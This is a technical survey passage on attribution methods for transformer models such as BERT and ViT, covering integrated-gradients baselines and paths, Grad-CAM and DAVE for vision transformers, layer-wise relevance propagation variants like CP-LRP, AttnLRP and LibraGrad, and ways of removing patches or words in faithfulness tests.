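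An all-zero baseline for integrated gradients doesn't match the embedding of any word in BERT's vocabulary. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in integrated gradients for a question-answering model and suggests that the zero baseline may be the reason. The main alternatives are a row of [PAD] tokens, which normally fill up short texts, and a row of [MASK] tokens. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) also considers the average of all embeddings. It keeps the special tokens the same in the baseline and the input so that their scores are zero.

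*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared a model's output on rows of [MASK] tokens with its output on rows of [PAD] tokens. With 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for [MASK] and 0.80 for [PAD]. With a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, both far from zero, so [MASK] isn't neutral at every length.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for using [MASK] as a baseline because the model learned in pre-training to treat it as a missing word. The paper adds that models which generate text from left to right have no such token. The argument is only partly convincing for BERT, because pre-training masked at most 15% of a text, while the baseline is made entirely of [MASK] tokens.

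### Paths between words

Even with a good baseline, the points on the straight line between it and the input are not embeddings of real words, so BERT's gradient there may have little to do with how it reads real text. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaced the straight line with a path that passes through or near the embeddings of real words. This requires searching for neighbouring words at each step.

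Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that because ordinary integrated gradients move all the word embeddings at once, the intermediate sentences may mean something quite different from the original. His method moves one word at a time from [MASK] to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

Enguehard tested the three methods on BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, using three sets of film reviews. The table shows comprehensiveness for BERT on two of these sets, with the top 20% of words masked (higher is better).

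| Method | SST-2, [PAD] | SST-2, [MASK] | IMDb, [PAD] | IMDb, [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.117 | 0.302 |
| Discretized | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.192 | 0.207 |
| Sequential | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.352 | 0.364 |

The discretized path outperformed the straight one in all nine combinations of model and dataset when the baseline was [PAD], but did worse in all nine when it was [MASK]. The advantage that Sanyal and Ren reported therefore depended on the baseline, and changing the baseline token improved ordinary integrated gradients more than changing the path did. However, the tests mask words, which may favour scores computed from a [MASK] baseline.

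The sequential method had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations with [MASK], but its scores don't satisfy completeness for the sentence as a whole. Enguehard shows that the scores for one word's embedding add up to $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$, where $\bar{x}^i$ is the sentence with only word $i$ masked. Before normalisation, the word's score is therefore the change in the output when [MASK] replaces that word. This is the simpler rule from the first section, whose scores for "not good" didn't add up to the change in probability.

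Gradients are therefore unnecessary for getting only a score per word, because running the model once on the full sentence and once with each word masked gives the same numbers. Enguehard's computation for BERT on 2,000 IMDb reviews took about five days on one graphics card. The good results are better evidence for masking single words in their real context than for integrating gradients.

### From pixels to patches

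A ViT's input is continuous, so gradients can be taken at the pixels, but the resulting map often looks like a grid. The model multiplies each patch's pixel values by the same matrix $W$ to get the patch's embedding. If $g$ is the gradient at that embedding, the gradient at the pixels is $W^{\top}g$. Each patch's map is therefore a mixture of the same learned patterns, the rows of $W$, with weights that can change abruptly at the patch border. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared gradient-based maps for a ViT-B/16 and two convolutional networks, and found this patchwise structure consistently in the ViT.

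One can remove the pattern within patches by pooling, that is, by giving each patch a single score. If one sums gradient times input over a patch, the result is

$$p^{\top}(W^{\top}g) = (Wp)^{\top}g,$$

which is the dot product of the patch's projected vector with the gradient at its embedding. This is the same operation as the dot product for a word in BERT. Summing absolute values instead discards the signs, as the norm does for words.

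The baseline matters here too. Integrated gradients multiply by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, even if it belongs to the black cat that the model recognised. Gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero, which is usually a greyish tone rather than black because standard ImageNet preprocessing subtracts the average colour.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) tested these methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The table gives the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. A random pixel would land there about 60% of the time. The last column shows how much the ViT's map changes when the image changes slightly.

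| Method | ResNet-50, hits | ViT-B/16, hits | ViT-B/16, instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 2.69 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.64 | 3.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

On the ViT, only SmoothGrad does clearly better than picking a random pixel. The hits measure plausibility, and Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values first, so evidence against the class counted as much as evidence for it. Still, noise seems to be a large part of the problem, since averaging over noisy copies of the image cuts the plain gradient's instability by almost three quarters. Integrated gradients solve saturation, but their path changes the brightness of the whole image and doesn't average over neighbouring images as SmoothGrad does.

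### Grad-CAM needs an earlier layer

Grad-CAM avoids the pixels and works on a layer inside the network. In a convolutional network, each layer outputs a set of channels, each a small map of where some visual pattern occurs. For ViT, one arranges the patch vectors in their grid and treats each of the 768 entries as a channel. With $z_{ik}$ for entry $k$ of patch $i$ and $n$ patches, the weight of a channel and the score of a patch are

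$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_{ik}}, \qquad s_i = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_k \alpha_k z_{ik}\Bigr).$$

The usual choice for a convolutional network is the last layer, but this fails for a ViT that classifies from [CLS]. The classifier uses only the [CLS] vector from the final output, so the gradient for every patch vector there is zero, which makes all the weights $\alpha_k$ zero and the map blank. Moving back to the last feed-forward network doesn't help, since it processes each token separately. The vectors have to come from before the last self-attention step, in which [CLS] still receives information from the patches. Nishankar and colleagues use the normalised vectors that enter the last layer, the standard choice in a popular software library.

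Averaging the gradient over patches can also hide a channel's contribution. In many convolutional networks, the classifier averages each channel over the whole image, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses nothing. In a ViT, the gradient can differ between patches. If a channel has gradients of +1 and −1 at two patches, its weight is zero and it disappears from the map, however much it contributed at either patch.

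Some implementations instead take the weights from the gradient at [CLS]. This avoids a blank map at the final layer, but it applies a direction meant for [CLS] to the patch vectors. That is similar to the patch decoding that Schaffer and colleagues found to be inverted in some models.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places in each layer where the vectors could be taken. With twelve layers and two ways to weight the channels, that makes 144 versions of Grad-CAM for a single ViT-B/16. When they drew the maps for a photograph of a terrier, some highlighted the dog, others highlighted the surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the dog.

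Wall and colleagues also read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to ViT-based models. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, 13 cited nothing, and just 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that did. The sample covers a few large venues, so the shares may differ elsewhere. A paper that reports only "Grad-CAM on a ViT" hasn't specified its method, and its authors could have picked whichever map looked best. Benchmark results for Grad-CAM also conflict, and a later section compares them.

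### DAVE

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) removes part of the gradient to try to get clean pixel-level maps. It writes each ViT layer as an input-dependent matrix times the input, plus a constant: $F(X) = L(X)X + B$. For self-attention, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights. By the product rule, the gradient consists of $L(X)$ and a term that describes how $L(X)$ changes with the input. DAVE drops this term.

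For GELU, gradient times input can have the opposite sign from the output. GELU multiplies $x$ by a probability $\Phi(x)$, so its derivative is $\Phi(x) + x\Phi'(x)$. At $x = -1$, the derivative is 0.159 − 0.242 = −0.083, so gradient times input is +0.083, although the output is −0.159. If we treat $\Phi(x)$ as a constant when differentiating, the gradient is just $\Phi(x)$, and gradient times input is 0.159 × (−1) = −0.159, which equals the output.

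However, DAVE treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out the part of the gradient that would show when a patch matters mainly because it makes [CLS] attend to another patch.

The remaining map still has a grid pattern. DAVE therefore repeats the computation for 50 altered copies of the image, with random flips, rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to a tenth of the image and added noise. It undoes the flip, rotation and shift on each map, averages the maps and multiplies the result by the original image. The dog's ears are in the same place on each realigned map, while the grid's position varies, so the grid averages out. For standard ViTs, a copy at the maximum noise setting contains half the original signal plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. The final map therefore describes the model's behaviour over a fairly wide neighbourhood of images, which may differ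 from its behaviour on the original image.

Wróbel and colleagues ran two tests of where DAVE's attribution falls. In the grid test, they combined four images of different classes into one and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on that class's quarter, with 25% expected by chance. In the box test, they measured how much fell inside a human-drawn box around the object. DeiT-III is a ViT with a different training recipe, and AttnLRP is a relevance-propagation method explained in the next section. All figures are percentages.

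| Method | Grid, ViT-B/16 | Grid, DeiT-III | Box, ViT-B/16 | Box, DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.67 | 30.01 | 55.33 | 67.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 | 31.48 | 56.02 | 68.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.86 | 31.68 | 58.51 | 68.12 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 53.84 | 60.75 | 77.65 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 54.98 | 52.27 | 80.82 | 81.94 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 65.76 | 78.60 | 82.43 |

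DAVE is far ahead of the other gradient methods in every test on both models. In the grid test, its lead over the best competitor of any kind is large for DeiT-III but under two points for ViT-B/16, where the method of Chefer and colleagues beats it in the box test. The grid test is more informative than the box test because a map that ignores the target class can't do well on it. To test faithfulness, Wróbel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, and the target probability stayed highest with DAVE on both models.

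### SkipPLUS

Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, deal with noise by leaving out the early layers. Any attribution method can explain the second half of a network on its own, if one treats the token vectors at the halfway point as the input. For a model with layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$, an attribution method $A$ and $m$ equal to $L/2$, rounded up, SkipPLUS adds the maps from every starting point in the second half:

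$$\mathrm{SkipPLUS}(x) = \sum_{l=m}^{L-1} A(f_l, x_l),$$

where $x_l$ are the vectors entering layer $l$ and $f_l$ is the network from there on. A variant called PLUS starts the sum at layer 0. With gradient times input as $A$ and twelve layers, SkipPLUS computes the dot product of vector and gradient for each patch at the entrance to each of the last six layers, and adds the six results.

Mehri and colleagues noticed the need for this when using DecompX, a method from text models that splits each token's vector into contributions and follows them to the class score. On ViT, its maps were noisy when it started from the first layer and much cleaner when it started later. They tested many methods with and without SkipPLUS on two ImageNet models, using 5,000 images, and on a ViT for bone X-rays, using 2,000. DecompX with SkipPLUS beat all the others, including TransMM, on insertion, deletion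 and agreement with object outlines, except in the insertion tests on one model, where it came close to the best. Gradient times input with SkipPLUS was also among the strongest methods, so gradients can still be useful deeper in the network, even though gradient times input does poorly at the pixels.

Mehri and colleagues chose the middle layer after trying different starting points, so the choice may be partly fitted to their tests and models. SkipPLUS also assumes that a vector halfway through the network still belongs to its patch. The outlier tokens that Darcet and colleagues described break this assumption and would lead SkipPLUS to credit the wrong patch. A method that starts at the pixels avoids this error but has to pass through the noisy early layers. Mehri and colleagues leave text models to future work. Context-aware layer-wise integrated gradients are a more recent attempt to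 use several layers and are discussed in the comparison of text and images.

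## How does relevance propagation change the backward pass?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, changes the backward pass itself, whereas gradient times input, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM use the gradient that the ordinary backward pass computes. LRP divides the target class's score among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each share among the inputs of the layer below, and so on down to the patches or words. Each neuron or token's share is called its relevance.

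### The basic rule

In a linear layer, neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i + b_j$. LRP divides the neuron's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what each input contributed to this sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \epsilon}\,R_j.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ has the same sign as $z_j$ and prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 adds contributions of 6 and −2 to get 4. The first input receives 6/4 = 1.5 and the second receives −2/4 = −0.5.

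These shares add up to 1, the relevance that entered the layer, a property called conservation. It resembles the efficiency axiom of the Shapley value, but it applies at every layer as well as to the whole network. Biases weaken conservation slightly. With a bias of 1, the neuron outputs 5, its inputs receive 1.2 and −0.4, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the bias and never reaches a token.

Conservation alone doesn't determine how much relevance each input receives, since giving each input 0.5 would conserve relevance too. A propagation rule also has to reflect what the layer computes.

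Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that gradient times input is itself a form of LRP. If one multiplies gradient by value at every layer, the chain rule gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{J_{ji}\,x_i}{y_j}\,R_j,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the layer's inputs and outputs and $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of $y_j$ with respect to $x_i$. In a linear layer this derivative is $W_{ji}$, so this is the basic rule without $\epsilon$. Many convolutional networks consist of linear layers and ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In these networks, gradient times input conserves the score except for the biases. In a transformer it doesn't.

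### Where gradient times input loses the score

Layer normalisation causes the largest loss. A simplified version divides the first entry of a vector by the vector's length:

$$y = \frac{x_1}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

At $x = (3, 4)$ the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The derivatives are 0.128 for $x_1$ and −0.096 for $x_2$, so gradient times input gives 3 × 0.128 = +0.384 and 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384. The scores sum to zero, although the output is 0.6.

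For the function $x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, the gradient-times-input scores sum to zero at any nonzero input. Their sum measures how fast the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion, and doubling both $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves this output unchanged. If we instead treat the length $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ as a constant, then for an input with $x_1 = 3$ and length 5, the function becomes $x_1/5$ and the scores are 0.6 and 0.

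Layer normalisation adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance before taking the square root. Ali and colleagues derive that a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$ of the relevance passes through. For a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, that is about one millionth. In BERT, every path goes through these layers because each normalisation comes after the skip connection's addition. ViT's skip connections bypass the normalisation inside each layer, but not the final one just before the classifier. Gradient times input at the last [CLS] vector therefore sums to almost zero whatever the class score is.

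Attention causes a different error because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If an attention weight is 0.5 and a value is 4, their product is 2, but gradient times input assigns 2 to each, which counts the output twice. The weight also comes from a softmax over comparisons of queries and keys. Following the gradient through that calculation adds a term that depends on the covariance between these comparisons and the token vectors. This term can be positive or negative, so some heads get too much relevance and others too little.

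### Fixed attention weights and norms

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the denominators in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. This makes both operations linear, so the basic rule applies. In code, the method blocks gradients through those quantities and then computes ordinary gradient times input. The prediction doesn't change, and the backward pass takes slightly less computation. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

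One test of the method on text transformers starts with a row of unknown-word tokens and restores the real words in order, highest score first. The first two columns of the table give the area under the probability curve, where higher is better. A second test removes words in order, smallest absolute score first, and measures the squared change in the logits, where lower is better.

| Method | SST-2, adding | IMDb, adding | SST-2, removing | IMDb, removing |
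|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 2.43 | 1.04 |
| TransMM | 0.821 | 0.872 | 2.26 | 1.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Only attention weights fixed | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Only normalisation fixed | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing how the backward pass handles normalisation. Holding only the attention weights constant helps little in tests that add words, and on IMDb it does slightly worse than plain gradient times input.

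The image test used a graph transformer to classify handwritten digits cut into irregular regions, so it is weak evidence about ViT. It does show that a method can rank inputs well without conserving relevance. On the digits, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the model's output, yet ranking by those scores achieved 0.942 in the adding test, compared with 0.948 for the full method.

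Conservation gives relevance scores a meaningful scale, since each score is a share of the output and can be compared across texts. Ali and colleagues used this to look for bias in a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. They explained the difference between its positive and negative scores and ranked the names in film reviews by relevance. "Lee", "barry" and "coen" were among the names that pushed most towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed most towards negative.

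The method passes no relevance to the queries and keys, so it gives "not" no credit for any effect on how much [CLS] attends to "good". DAVE has the same limitation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adds that early versions of LRP for transformers had no rule for the activation function in the feed-forward networks, where GELU distorts gradient times input.

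### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the attention weights in the explanation and give each type of operation its own rule:

- Linear layers use the basic rule.
- Functions of a single number, such as GELU, pass all their relevance to their one input.
- Layer normalisation passes relevance through its division unchanged, which has the same effect as fixing the denominator.
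- Matrix products split the relevance of each product equally between its two factors.
- The softmax uses a linear approximation that includes a bias.

For the attention output $O = AV$, the equal split gives the weight $A_{ji}$

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}\,R(O_{jp}),$$

and the value $V_{ip}$ the same expression summed over $j$. In the example of 0.5 × 4 = 2, weight and value receive 1 each, while the rules of Ali and colleagues would give the value all 2. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with the Shapley value. If the baseline is zero, the product is zero unless both factors are present, so symmetry gives them equal credit.

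The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. If $x_i$ is the softmax's input for token $i$, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R_j$ the relevance arriving at weight $j$, the rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Bigl(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Bigr).$$

For two words with softmax inputs 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 0.4 and the second has none, the first input receives 1 × (0.4 − 0.73 × 0.4) = 0.11 and the second receives 0. AttnLRP assigns the remaining 0.29 to the bias, so the relevance of the inputs is not strictly conserved. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is correct because a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ for each token, and none of that output should be attributed to the inputs.

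Two alternative rules preserve total relevance at the softmax. One passes relevance straight through, as in the relevance step of Chefer and colleagues' method, and the other spreads the bias evenly over the inputs. Both can assign relevance to an input that is nearly zero, and the next layer down then divides by that input. In an example with Llama 2, relevances ranged from −4 to 4 under AttnLRP but reached about $10^{15}$ in size under either alternative.

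For ViT, the basic rule gave noisy maps, so Achtibat and colleagues used the γ-rule, which increases the contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output. In the earlier example of 6 − 2 = 4, γ = 0.25 raises the 6 to 7.5 and the total to 5.5, so the inputs get shares of 1.36 and −0.36 instead of 1.5 and −0.5. Over many layers, these smaller opposing shares reduce the noise. Language models showed no visible noise under the basic rule, perhaps because text is discrete.

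They tested the method by setting inputs to zero in order of relevance and tracking the target logit. The table gives the area between the curve for zeroing the least relevant inputs first and the curve for zeroing the most relevant first, so a larger area is better. The inputs are the pixels of 3,200 ImageNet images for ViT and the tokens of film reviews for Llama 2. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled coalitions.

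| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Llama 2, IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 |
| TransMM | 2.60 | 1.61 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | – |
| CP-LRP, basic rule | 2.53 | 1.72 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 |

On ViT, the γ-rule accounts for nearly all of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP. It raises CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new attention rules add only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in ViT when speed matters. But γ needs tuning, and they used 0.25 for the patch embedding and 0.05 for most linear layers outside attention. They found that the same values worked best on two larger ViTs, but warn that other models may need different ones.

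SmoothGrad does no better than a random order here, although it was the best gradient method in the pointing test by Nishankar and colleagues. One reason may be that Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values, while Achtibat and colleagues kept the signs.

Like CP-LRP, AttnLRP needs only one backward pass, whereas removing each of 196 patches in turn needs 196 forward passes. AttnLRP is still used for generative models. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts its rules, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) computes LRP as a modified gradient times input. According to the second paper, a single pass gives the relevance of each vector in each layer, but not how much relevance flowed from one particular vector to another.

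### LibraGrad

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, arrive at similar corrections from the gradient side. Mehri was also the first author of SkipPLUS. LibraGrad leaves the prediction alone and changes the backward pass in four ways:

- In attention, the gradient flows only through the values.
- In GELU and similar functions, the gate that multiplies $x$ counts as a constant, as in DAVE.
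- In layer normalisation, the denominator counts as a constant.
- In newer feed-forward networks that multiply two branches, each branch's gradient is halved.

For a standard ViT, LibraGrad makes the corrections of Ali and colleagues plus one for GELU. Mehri and colleagues prove that these corrections restore a form of completeness in which the scores of the inputs and biases add up to the output. Since LibraGrad changes only gradients, it works with any method that uses them. Mehri and colleagues tried it with Grad-CAM, TransMM and FullGrad+, which sums gradient times input over all layers and includes the biases.

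The table shows results for ViT-B on 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 bone X-rays. The test removes the most relevant parts of the image first and measures the loss of accuracy, so a larger loss is better.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet, with LibraGrad | X-rays | X-rays, with LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.5 | – | 15.1 | – |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 | – | 22.8 | – |
| Gradient times input | 34.4 | 38.6 | 25.5 | 21.6 |
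| TransMM | 58.2 | 61.6 | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| Grad-CAM, summed over layers | 45.6 | 61.4 | 24.0 | 34.7 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 | 32.8 | 43.2 |

Mehri and colleagues report improvements across eight model families, including MLP-Mixer, which has no attention. They call the improvement universal, but gradient times input got worse on the X-rays.

That method also gained little on ImageNet, even though the correction fixes its sum, while FullGrad+ gained 19 points. So most of the benefit appears only when one combines the corrected gradients with scores from several layers, which fits the earlier finding from SkipPLUS that the first layers are the noisy ones.

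AttnLRP scored more than twice as high as TransMM in Achtibat and colleagues' test, but 20 points below it in Mehri and colleagues' test. Achtibat and colleagues removed single pixels and tracked the logit, whereas Mehri and colleagues tracked accuracy. AttnLRP's results also depend on the choice of γ. Each team's own method came out ahead in its own test. The section on image tests uses a benchmark of 13 methods to discuss such conflicts further.

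### Relevance that belongs to a position

All these methods stop at the vectors that enter the first layer, but each vector is the sum of a token's embedding and its position embedding. If an entry of 0.8 consists of 0.6 from the patch and 0.2 from its position, and receives a relevance of 0.4, the basic rule gives 0.3 to the patch and 0.1 to the position. If a ViT recognises sky partly because the blue patches are at the top of the image, the explanation should assign some relevance to their position.

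Ali and colleagues treat the sum of a token's word and position embeddings as the input, so their score for the token includes both. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers have been missing attribution to positions. The distinction also affects how to interpret a removal test, because replacing a word with [MASK] removes the word's embedding but leaves its position embedding in place. The test therefore can't confirm the position's share of the score.

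### Does LRP agree with leaving one token out?

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) evaluates LRP against leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records the change in the score. Leave-one-out depends only on the model's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same leave-one-out scores. Sundararajan and colleagues named this property implementation invariance.

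AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the factors of a product, which violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Take $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y = 24$. If a network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, AttnLRP assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which it then splits into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ instead, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Leave-one-out assigns 24 to every input in both networks, because setting any input to zero makes the output zero.

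I think the example is a good argument against the equal split, but it also shows a weakness in using leave-one-out scores as the reference. They total 72, three times the output, so no method that conserves the score could match them. The Shapley value gives each input 8, which adds up to 24 and doesn't depend on how the inputs are bracketed.

You et al. then tested small attention networks without a softmax, where $(QK^{\top})V$ and $Q(K^{\top}V)$ give the same result. With identical weights and images of handwritten digits, AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients agreed perfectly between the versions but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so agreement between versions doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. In BERT and ViT, the softmax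 comes between the two products, which prevents this regrouping.

In the second experiment, which is more relevant to BERT, You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT-Base models fine-tuned for film reviews. They expected the softmax rule to be inaccurate because it relies on the slope at the current attention weights, and removing a token can be a large change. The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and its score on a removal test like the one in Achtibat et al. Higher is better for both.

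| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDb, correlation | IMDb, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, skipping the softmax more than doubles the correlation. Switching to CP-LRP only in layers 7 to 12 raises it to 0.55, while switching only in layers 1 to 6 raises it to 0.29. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers. IMDb supports this less well, since the overall gain there is only 0.01 and switching only the last two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

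The removal columns also raise doubts about using leave-one-out as the reference. On IMDb, it scores less than half as high as either form of LRP. A long review often contains several words that support the same verdict, so removing one may change little even if the model relies on all of them together. Leave-one-out similarly failed on "not good" because it measures each word only with all the others present. You et al. acknowledge that masking a token may also produce inputs unlike those the model saw in training.

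For Llama 2, however, the earlier results of Achtibat and colleagues favour AttnLRP. Replacing CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's raised the removal score on IMDb from 1.72 to 2.09, and a new rule for the feed-forward networks raised it to 2.50. For BERT and ViT, the removal tests favour neither method clearly. AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST and ImageNet, and CP-LRP is ahead on IMDb. CP-LRP is simpler, so it seems a reasonable default for these encoders, unless one wants to explain the queries and keys themselves.

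### Rules for each architecture

Integrated gradients work on any differentiable model, but LRP needs a suitable rule for every operation in the network, and a single operation without one can distort the relevance scores in all the layers below it. Achtibat and colleagues derived their attention rules for standard softmax attention, which all the ViTs they tested use. Some vision transformers instead restrict attention to windows of neighbouring patches, and others use linear attention, which drops the softmax to save computation. Good results on a standard ViT may not carry over to these models. The experiment with the two orders of multiplication is a specific reason for caution with linear attention.

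*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a method designed to avoid writing new rules for each model. It follows the graph of elementary operations that software libraries already record to compute gradients, and applies a rule at each operation. This could greatly reduce the programming, but someone still has to choose the rule for each operation, and the choice between an equal split and fixed attention weights remains open.

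## How do you remove a patch or a word?

Shapley values and most tests of faithfulness require the model's score with some tokens removed. But a classifier only defines a score for complete inputs, so someone has to decide how to score "not good" without "good". They could use the score for the single word "not", the score for "not [MASK]", or the average score over phrases such as "not bad" and "not funny". BERT may give a different score under each method, so the attribution for "good" can depend on which one is used.

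### Painting over a patch or dropping it

The simplest way to remove a patch is to paint over it. This is still common. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets patches to zero in its faithfulness test, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) replaces them with their mean colour. Setting a patch to zero can make it black or, if done after preprocessing, grey. The model still processes the painted square as part of the image, and a black square could look like part of a real object, such as a piano.

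Setting a patch's embedding to zero doesn't remove its token. If the model adds the position embedding afterwards, the vector is no longer zero. Otherwise, layer normalisation turns the zeros into its learned shift, from which the model computes a key and a value as it does for any other token. Even a key of all zeros would get a positive attention weight, because the softmax turns a score of 0 into $e^0 = 1$ before dividing by the total.

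You can also replace a patch with one from another image. The new patch looks natural on its own, but it adds new content, such as a dog's ear in a picture of a boat.

With a ViT, it is cleaner to drop a patch's token without replacing it, which is possible because self-attention works with any number of tokens. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) drops the token after the model has added the position embeddings, so the remaining patches keep their original positions.

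### Masking before the softmax

Dropping tokens leaves images in a batch with different numbers of tokens, which is awkward to compute. Covert and colleagues get the same result by keeping all the tokens and masking the attention to the hidden ones. Let $M$ be a matrix with 1 in the columns of visible tokens, including [CLS], and 0 in the columns of hidden ones. Every head in every layer then computes

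$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top} - (1-M)\cdot\infty}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $\infty$ stands for a very large number in the code and $(1-M)\cdot\infty$ is zero for visible tokens. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, hidden tokens get no weight and the other weights in each row still sum to 1. The hidden tokens keep computing vectors of their own, but no visible token reads them, so [CLS] ends up with the same vector as if they had never been there. (Some ViTs classify from the average of the patch vectors instead of [CLS], and that average must leave out the hidden patches too.)

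Masking after the softmax gives a different result. Suppose [CLS] gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.3 to patch A and 0.5 to patch B, and we want to remove B.

| | [CLS] | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B masked before the softmax | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| B masked after the softmax | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the attention output is only half as long as it should be, while the skip connection adds its usual amount. B still affects the result, because its comparison with [CLS] remains in the softmax's denominator. If B's original weight had been 0.8, the remaining weights would sum to 0.2.

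*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) removes tokens by setting their columns in the attention matrices to zero, which has this problem unless one rescales the rows. Rescaling them to sum to 1, as Serrano and Smith did, gives the same weights as masking before the softmax.

### How far do predictions drift?

Covert and colleagues compared these options on ViT-Base models for three datasets: ten ImageNet classes, bone X-rays and pet breeds. They removed random patches and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's class probabilities for the full image and for the partial one. For two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$, this is

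$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

which is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise.

They tested zero pixels, zero embeddings, random patches, and masking before and after the softmax on models with no further training. When fewer than 49 of the 196 patches (25%) were missing, most methods only slightly raised the divergence from the original predictions. Beyond that, the divergence kept growing for all the unmodified models.

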